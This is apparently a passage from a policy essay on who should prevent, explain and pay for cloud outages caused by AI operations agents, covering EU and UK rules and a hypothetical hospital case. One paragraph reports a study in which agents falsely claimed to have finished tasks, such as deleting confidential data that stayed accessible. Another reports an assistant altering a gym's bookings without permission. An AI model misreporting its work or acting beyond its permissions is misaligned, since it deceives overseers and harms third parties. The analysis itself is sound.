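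A designated supplier has to give supervisors information and allow on-site inspections. Supervisors can fine it for refusing, but they can only recommend how to fix a weakness. If the supplier doesn't follow a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using the service. They would probably hesitate to do this with a large cloud provider, since moving many banks at once could cause the disruption they want to prevent.

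PayTechLaw reports that the supervisory authorities planned to have about 30 supervisors for this work from 2026. That is fewer than two for each designated firm, although staff from national authorities join the inspection teams. The supervisors can examine how a company controls its agents and review records of past failures, but they could check only a tiny fraction of the changes agents make.

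Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that some suppliers which arguably meet the criteria are missing from the list. One is Cloudflare, which had a worldwide outage on the day the authorities published the list. The law firm suggests that supervisors could reach such companies indirectly, by examining how the designated firms choose their subcontractors. Supervisors might use the same method to reach an AI developer whose model runs a cloud company's agent.

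In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to finance. Designated suppliers have governance duties similar to those of regulated financial firms. Regulators can't use their powers under this regime over a supplier until the Treasury designates it, even if many banks depend on it. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year, which means the regime did not yet cover them.

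Outside finance, NIS2 lets national authorities inspect large cloud providers and hospitals without waiting for a failure. A cloud provider answers mainly to the authorities of the country where it has its main EU establishment. If that country is Ireland, a Dutch regulator that wants to know why a Dutch hospital lost its records may have to ask the Irish authorities for help.

The UK divides this work among twelve regulators. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government opposes the idea, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A single regulator would more easily notice that a bank, a hospital and a water company had all had trouble with the same agent, but it might know less about how a hospital works. In November 2026, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen the scope of regulation and give regulators enough resources (Martin, 2026, *British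 government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

Inspection and reporting can also discourage good record-keeping. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its AI closely produces evidence a regulator can use against it, while one that monitors little can more plausibly claim ignorance. Regulators could weaken this incentive by treating missing logs as a failure in their own right.

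### Compensating people who suffer harm

Fines under NIS2 go to the state, not to customers, so people who want compensation need another law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some of them. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the person has shown that one is likely. A maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability.

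The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability, and the directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes. A shop that loses a day's sales therefore cannot claim under the directive, and neither can a car-rental firm whose bookings an agent deletes. Both rely on their contracts and on ordinary negligence law.

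Frequent updates could make the start date hard to apply to an agent. The old rules might still cover an agent that was first sold in 2025, even if its supplier has changed it every month since. But the directive can treat a substantially modified product as new, so a major update after 9 December could bring the agent under the new rules.

English law is less favourable to an injured patient, because software supplied online may not count as a product. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed that software and AI should count as products however companies supply them, and that courts should be able to presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports.

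### One agent's error, a bank and a hospital

Suppose a cloud company that has its main EU establishment in the Netherlands and is on the DORA list runs an operations agent based on another company's AI model. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday in January 2027, the agent applies a wrong network setting, and a cloud region stops working until 3 p.m. A bank can't process card payments. A hospital postpones 40 appointments, and a patient has a severe reaction to a drug because the doctor can't see her allergy record.

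| Party | Rules on prevention | First report due | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent supplier | Few specific to this use before December 2027 | Only if its model is among the most capable and the incident qualifies | The European Commission, for such models |
| Cloud company | NIS2 | 9 a.m. on Wednesday | The national cyber authority and EU financial supervisors |
| Bank | DORA | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and by 9 a.m. on Wednesday | Financial supervisors |
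| Hospital | NIS2 | 9 a.m. on Wednesday | The national cyber or health authority |

These times assume that everyone notices the failure at once. NIS2 also requires the cloud company to tell affected customers "without undue delay", where appropriate. If the company waited to tell them until its first report was due, the region would already have been working again for 18 hours.

The bank and the hospital can claim service credits from the cloud company, but they cannot use the Product Liability Directive. The injured patient can claim under the directive, and she could also sue the hospital if it had no usable fallback. Her claim over the agent is less certain. The cloud company might argue that it provided a service and never sold an agent to her or the hospital. The model's developer might argue that the model was sound and that the cloud company gave it too much authority. The 40 patients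 whose appointments were moved would have no claim under the directive unless the delay injured them.

If the same failure happened in London, the cloud company would not yet have to give the 24-hour notification set out in the Bill, and financial regulators could inspect it as a critical third party only if the Treasury had designated it. In the United States, the equivalent federal rule would require the cloud company to notify the bank of an outage this long, but not the hospital.

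### Where the rules leave gaps

The bank has much better protection than the hospital, even though they depend on the same machines. Supervisors chose the firms on the DORA list using registers of financial companies' contracts. A company that ran records systems for most of Europe's hospitals but had no banks as customers would not qualify. The hospital benefits indirectly when a weakness that financial supervisors find in a shared cloud region is fixed. But supervisors concerned with financial stability might accept an outage at 3 a.m., when few people are making payments, even though an emergency department would still need its records.

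The UK Bill would partly fill this gap by letting regulators designate critical suppliers in other sectors. The government's examples include companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The Bill would also cover companies that control at least 300 megawatts of smart appliances, equivalent to roughly 43,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each. One faulty agent controlling that much load could disturb the grid.

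None of the reporting rules described here requires operators to say which AI model their agent used. If the same model update caused small failures at twenty hospitals in one week, each failure might fall below the reporting threshold, and nobody would have a duty to connect them. Even if all twenty hospitals reported, their regulators might treat the failures as unrelated configuration errors.

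The company that supplies the agent has the fewest duties in the worked example. Its customers can demand more from it by contract, and a large bank or cloud company probably will. A hospital that buys the same agent on standard terms has little power to demand more. The supplier may be the only company that knows about similar failures elsewhere.

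## How responsibility should be divided

Existing contracts and laws leave much of the cost of an outage with organisations that could not have prevented it. A better arrangement must specify who has to prevent a failure, who has to explain it afterwards and who has to pay for the harm. These may be different companies. For example, a cloud provider may be best able to prevent an agent's mistake, even if only the agent's supplier can explain it.

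Suppose a cloud provider buys an operations agent to manage its network traffic. The supplier sets the agent to require human approval for any change that affects a whole region, but the provider turns this requirement off so that repairs at night go faster. One morning the agent misreads a maintenance notice and sends a busy region's traffic to a smaller region, which can't carry it. Customers in both regions lose service for five hours. One customer is a hospital that has a plan for working on paper but has never tested it. Its emergency printouts are a month old, an urgent blood result reaches the ward three hours late, and a patient suffers lasting kidney damage.

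### Four rules for dividing responsibility

One rule is that responsibility should follow control. Here, the provider would be responsible, because it gave the agent its permissions and switched approval off.

But a company might then escape responsibility by controlling less. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. The provider could say that the agent was making the decisions by the time of the outage. Responsibility should therefore depend on the control a company could have kept, such as the approval the provider chose not to require, as well as the control it used.

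The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Suppose outages like this one cost 300 hospitals a total of $2 million a year on average. If requiring approval cost the provider $200,000 a year and prevented three quarters of the harm, it would save the hospitals $1.5 million. If each hospital instead spent $10,000 a year testing its paper plan, and this halved the harm, the tests would cost $3 million and save only $1 million.

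The provider can prevent this kind of outage more cheaply. But testing a hospital's plan also helps when ransomware, a faulty update or a power cut stops its computers. If all these failures cost the hospitals $12 million a year, the tests would save $6 million, twice what they cost. A hospital should therefore test its plan even if the provider is to blame for most cloud outages.

Sometimes the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost had no part in the failure. During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, Brazilian lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they need to file documents, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines for both days, which probably prevented most of the legal harm at little cost. If the Council had not suspended them, making it pay for missed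 deadlines would still seem odd, so Calabresi's rule is more convincing as a guide to who should prevent harm than to who should pay for it.

Courts would also struggle to work out what each precaution would have cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a simpler test in 1972, in which courts ask who was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That is usually the provider, because it knows how many customers share a region and how often its agents make mistakes.

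Under strict liability, whoever deploys an agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody proves carelessness. English judges applied such a rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, but they failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay, although he had not been careless himself. If a similar rule applied to cloud providers, a patient harmed by an agent would not have to prove whether the provider or its supplier made the mistake.

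Holding providers strictly liable only for outages caused by agents could make outages more common. Suppose a provider's engineers would cause four regional outages in ten years and an agent only two. If the provider must compensate people for the agent's outages but not the engineers', it may save money by keeping the engineers. The law could avoid this by applying the same rule to every outage of a shared service. Disputes over whether an outage was "user error" or "AI error", like the one over Kiro, would then matter less to the people harmed.

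The total cost could also exceed what a company can insure. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event discussed mandatory insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act. This American law requires operators of nuclear reactors to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and it limits their total liability. Such a scheme would suit a few large cloud providers better than the thousands of smaller organisations that deploy agents.

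The last rule makes customers bear any loss that a reasonable fallback would have avoided. The House of Lords applied a similar rule to losses after a breach of contract in *British Westinghouse v Underground Electric Railways* (1912), and the same principle could reduce any damages Delta wins from CrowdStrike. If a hospital failed to prepare before the outage, a court might instead reduce its damages for contributory negligence.

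This rule could reward a careless provider for having badly prepared customers. It would also be unfair to the patient, who had no fallback of her own. An untested plan should therefore reduce only the hospital's compensation, and only by the amount that a test would have saved.

Control and cost are good guides to who should prevent a failure, but they are less useful for deciding who should pay, because a patient rarely has the evidence to prove either. Strict liability works better for deciding who pays, with a reduction for customers that neglected a cheap fallback. None of the four rules determines who should explain the failure. Whoever holds the evidence should explain it, even a company that was not at fault and owes no compensation.

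### Too many people to blame, or only one

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. In the hypothetical outage, the supplier let customers switch approval off, a manager at the provider did so, an engineer wrote an unclear maintenance notice, and a hospital administrator kept postponing the paper drill. Each could truthfully say that the patient might not have been harmed if someone else had acted differently.

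Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies, describes a task that passes through separate planning, retrieval and execution agents. If the outcome is wrong, investigators may not be able to tell from fragmented logs which agent or design choice caused it. The best protection is to assign each duty to a named company in advance, so that investigators can at least see which company neglected its duty.

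The opposite mistake is to put all the blame on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

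At the hospital, the ward doctor who did not follow up on the missing blood result is most likely to be blamed. At the provider, an engineer who approves an agent's requests might be blamed. If the provider had kept human approval turned on, one engineer judging 200 requests in an eight-hour shift without breaks would have had 2.4 minutes for each. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact actions but warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

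An approver should share the blame only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse. Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, doesn't excuse an engineer who had only ten requests to review and approved them all without reading them. A record of how long each approval took, and how often the engineer refused, would help investigators distinguish careless approvers from those who had no real chance to refuse.

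### The Homeland Security framework of 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security published a framework on AI in critical infrastructure on 14 November 2024. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the framework's recommendations for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, civil society, and the public sector. Cloud providers should vet their suppliers, test their systems and watch for unusual activity. Developers should evaluate real-world risks and support independent assessments. Owners and operators should set up human oversight, train staff, include AI in their incident plans and ensure their systems have backups.

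The framework lists human oversight among the responsibilities of infrastructure owners and operators, but not among those of cloud providers. In the hypothetical outage, however, the cloud provider switched approval off. The most sensible reading is that a provider that runs an agent on its own network belongs in both groups, since information technology is one of the 16 sectors the framework covers. Health care is another, so the hospital also has duties as an owner and operator, including keeping a backup. The recommendations deal mainly with prevention and do not cover who should compensate the patient.

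Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that the DHS framework was voluntary from the start. The department wrote it with an AI Safety and Security Board that included leading AI companies. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the department's secretary, expected board members to follow the guidelines in their own organisations and hoped others would do the same.

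That source of pressure soon disappeared. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The department then abolished the board, effective 7 March, through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed the framework in September 2025, so the department does not seem to have withdrawn it along with the board.

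Related work has slowed too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the department improve its guidance on assessing AI risks, and lists that recommendation as open. The department replied that a review had paused work under a wider memorandum on infrastructure, and that it did not expect final guidance before June 2026. A company can still use the 2024 framework as a checklist, but its customers can't enforce the framework.

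### The Five Eyes guidance of 2026

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Its advice on design is for developers, its advice on testing is for developers and vendors, and its advice on running the agent is for vendors and operators.

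The agencies say designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions or write to its logs, and it should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. Operators should widen the agent's authority in stages and reduce it after failures.

By these standards, the provider was wrong to let an agent redirect a whole region's traffic without approval. Using an agent at all was arguably wrong, because the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice would rule out using the agents that Amazon and Microsoft sell for repairing important live systems. The agencies also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, which would be less necessary if agents did only low-risk work. They may give it because an agent assigned a minor task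 can still take a dangerous action, or because they expect many companies to ignore the stricter advice.

The guidance is less helpful on who should answer for a failure. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to define legal accountability in their policies, but don't say which company should be held responsible. The guidance is largely not written for a hospital that depends on someone else's agent and runs none itself, even though the hospital's duty to keep a working fallback is one of the most important.

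### Duties in the hypothetical outage

Each duty in the table falls to the party that can carry it out. The cloud provider is also the operator because it runs the agent.

| Duty | Agent supplier | Cloud provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Deliver the agent with approval on for wide changes | Keep approval on and block changes the agent doesn't need to make | Keep other companies' agents away from its emergency copies |
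| Testing | Test common and unusual faults and disclose the failures | Test the agent on a copy of its own network | Test the records system's emergency mode |
| Staged release | Send updates to a few operators first | Let the agent move a small share of traffic first | Spread its own software updates over several days |
| Logs | Record what the agent read and did | Store the logs where the agent can't alter them | Record delays and their effects on patients |
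| Stopping the agent | Build a stop that leaves systems in a known state | Train staff to use it, and keep it working when the cloud is down | Report faults it notices |
| Notification | Warn every operator of a defect | Tell customers at once which services have failed | Tell wards, patients and ambulance services |
| Fallback | Keep the previous version available | Say which services could fail together | Maintain a paper plan and test it |
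| Unfinished transactions | Make the agent check before it retries | Help customers find out which requests went through | Compare orders and doses with paper notes |

The provider and the hospital were both negligent, the provider over permissions and the hospital over its fallback plan. If the outage cost the hospital $100,000 and a tested plan would have saved $30,000, the provider should pay the hospital $70,000. The patient should be able to claim full compensation from either and leave the two to divide the bill. The provider should bear the larger share because it caused the outage, but the hospital should bear some because a drill would probably have revealed that the printouts were old.

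In this version the supplier owes nothing, because it delivered the agent with approval turned on. The supplier should still help explain why the agent misread the notice, since the provider may be unable to tell from its own logs.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy that some legal scholars suggest. Under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, a court can make a company give up profits gained unjustly at others' expense. In this example, the provider saved $200,000 a year by switching approval off. Taking that money away would remove the reward for a bad decision, but the sum might not cover the care of even one badly injured patient. The remedy could therefore only supplement ordinary compensation.

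### Changing one fact at a time

If the agent arrived with approval turned off, the supplier should pay part of the cost, because it could have changed the default for every customer at almost no expense. The provider should still have checked the setting, since it is an expert buyer. If a small hospital had bought the same agent, the supplier's share should be larger.

*The supplier knew of the defect.* Suppose the supplier knew that the agent had misread similar notices at another company but didn't warn the provider. Nobody else could have given that warning, so the supplier should pay most of the cost. Its contract may prevent this. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI supplier's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term is reasonable for mistakes caused by settings the customer controls,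 but much harder to justify for a defect that only the supplier knew about. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) argues that the legal gaps are especially large for developers of AI models.

If an engineer approved the change, the provider still owes the hospital and the patient just as much. But to explain what happened, investigators also have to ask what the engineer saw and how long they had to decide.

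If an ordinary script had redirected the traffic instead of an agent, the provider should pay just as much. It could probably explain the failure more easily, since its engineers could reproduce the mistake by rerunning the script with the same inputs, which might not work with an agent.

If the hospital had tested its plan and the patient still suffered harm, the provider should pay for all of it. But if the plan worked and managers waited three hours to use it despite a prompt warning from the provider, the hospital's share should be larger than in the original case, because it had both the warning and the means to act on it.

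*The hospital ran the agent.* If the hospital's technicians had let an agent manage their rented servers, and it had misdirected only the hospital's traffic, the hospital would take over most of the provider's duties in the table. The provider would still have to enforce the limits the hospital set. A hospital can't test an agent as thoroughly as a cloud company can, so the supplier would have to do more of the testing.

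If the agent had broken into another company's network to find spare capacity, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026 could become relevant. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill could make both the builders and the operators of agents liable, even criminally, when an agent hacks something. It would probably not help the patient in the original case, where the agent hacked nothing. Criminal cases would also be difficult. Speakers at the event Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that it is still partly unsettled how courts will apply current law to AI companies, and that it can be hard to prove what a company knew or intended.

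### When agents may start work again

A provider can say when its own service is working again, but it often can't tell a customer whether a particular order, payment or prescription went through before the failure. Someone at the customer has to check, ideally before any agent resumes work.

Eurasia Review reports, for example, that the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment services closed over a weekend in November 2026, even after Microsoft had begun restoring email. Staff checked the services and reopened them one at a time, and all were working by Monday afternoon. Residents could pay at the counter in the meantime.

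An agent might not wait for such checks. In a hypothetical case from Eurasia Review, a hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. A staff member phones and learns that the boxes are already on a truck, while the agent's record still lists the order as awaiting confirmation. If the agent tries again, the hospital gets a second shipment, but keeping every agent switched off until staff have checked everything could delay supplies that the hospital urgently needs.

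Engineers can prevent many duplicate orders by making requests idempotent, which means that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. The agent attaches a unique number to each order. If the supplier receives the same number again, it returns the original confirmation instead of creating a new order.

This fails if the supplier deletes the numbers too soon. The Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. If an agent placed an order just before the outage and retried it afterward, a supplier that kept numbers for 24 hours might already have deleted that order's number. The method also fails if staff reorder by telephone, because the new order won't carry the agent's number. An approval from before the outage may also be out of date, for example if the patient who needed the supplies has moved to another hospital.

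An agent's report that it finished a task is weak evidence that it did. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers interact with agents for two weeks in a live test environment. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so these cases do not show how often false reports occur in ordinary work. They are still a good reason to check the supplier's records before believing the agent.

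Agents should also resume gradually. If thousands of them resend their requests at once, they could overload the recovering service, as the waiting traffic did to Microsoft's gateways. A hospital could first let its agents read records and prepare drafts, then make changes that are easy to reverse, and only later spend money or alter prescriptions. The provider could tell customers how quickly to reconnect.

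The hospital must be able to stop its agents from acting while the cloud is down. Eurasia Review warns that the agent, the override and the backup application may all depend on the same identity service. It suggests a test that a customer could require before buying an agent. The tester simulates an order that the supplier accepts but does not confirm, has an employee check it through another channel, and then reconnects the agent. The agent passes if the hospital ends up with exactly one order.

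### People with no contract and customers with no bargaining power

Agents can already harm strangers in small ways. An AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system without permission to reserve classes for its user, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. That customer had chosen neither the assistant nor its settings. The gym could probably have prevented the harm most cheaply, by stopping one customer's software from changing another's booking. But the assistant's user and supplier shouldn't escape responsibility just because the gym's security was weak.

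The injured patient has a much stronger claim to compensation than a shop that couldn't take card payments during the five-hour outage, and existing product liability rules may help her. The shop is harder to protect. If everyone who lost money could sue for the full amount, a single mistake might bankrupt the provider, and lawyers would take much of the money.

A fixed payment would be a reasonable compromise for such losses. The EU already requires airlines to pay set amounts for many cancellations and long delays, and passengers do not have to prove what they lost. Paying $50 to each of 100,000 shops would cost a cloud provider $5 million. The provider may not know which shops lost service, so the shops' card-payment companies would have to identify them and pass the money on. Some shops would receive more than they lost and others far less, but nearly all would get something without going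 to court.

Small customers have a contract but can't negotiate its terms. A clinic with five doctors can't make a cloud company keep requiring approval for changes, and it probably can't afford to run its systems on a second cloud. The law should therefore set a few duties that a contract can't remove, such as prompt notification and approval for changes that affect a whole region. A national health service could also negotiate for all its clinics.

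The standard for a reasonable fallback should depend on the customer's size. The clinic could print the next day's appointments and its patients' current medicines each evening, which might take 20 minutes. If it didn't, it should bear the losses that the printout would have prevented, but it should not be denied compensation because it lacked a second cloud. A large hospital group with its own engineers should have to do much more.

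These protections would raise the price of cloud services for all customers, including those who don't need them. A photo-sharing site might reasonably prefer a cheaper service with no compensation for outages. Providers could offer one, but a clinic short of money might choose it too, and its patients would have no say. The cheaper service should therefore not be available for work that could affect someone's safety.
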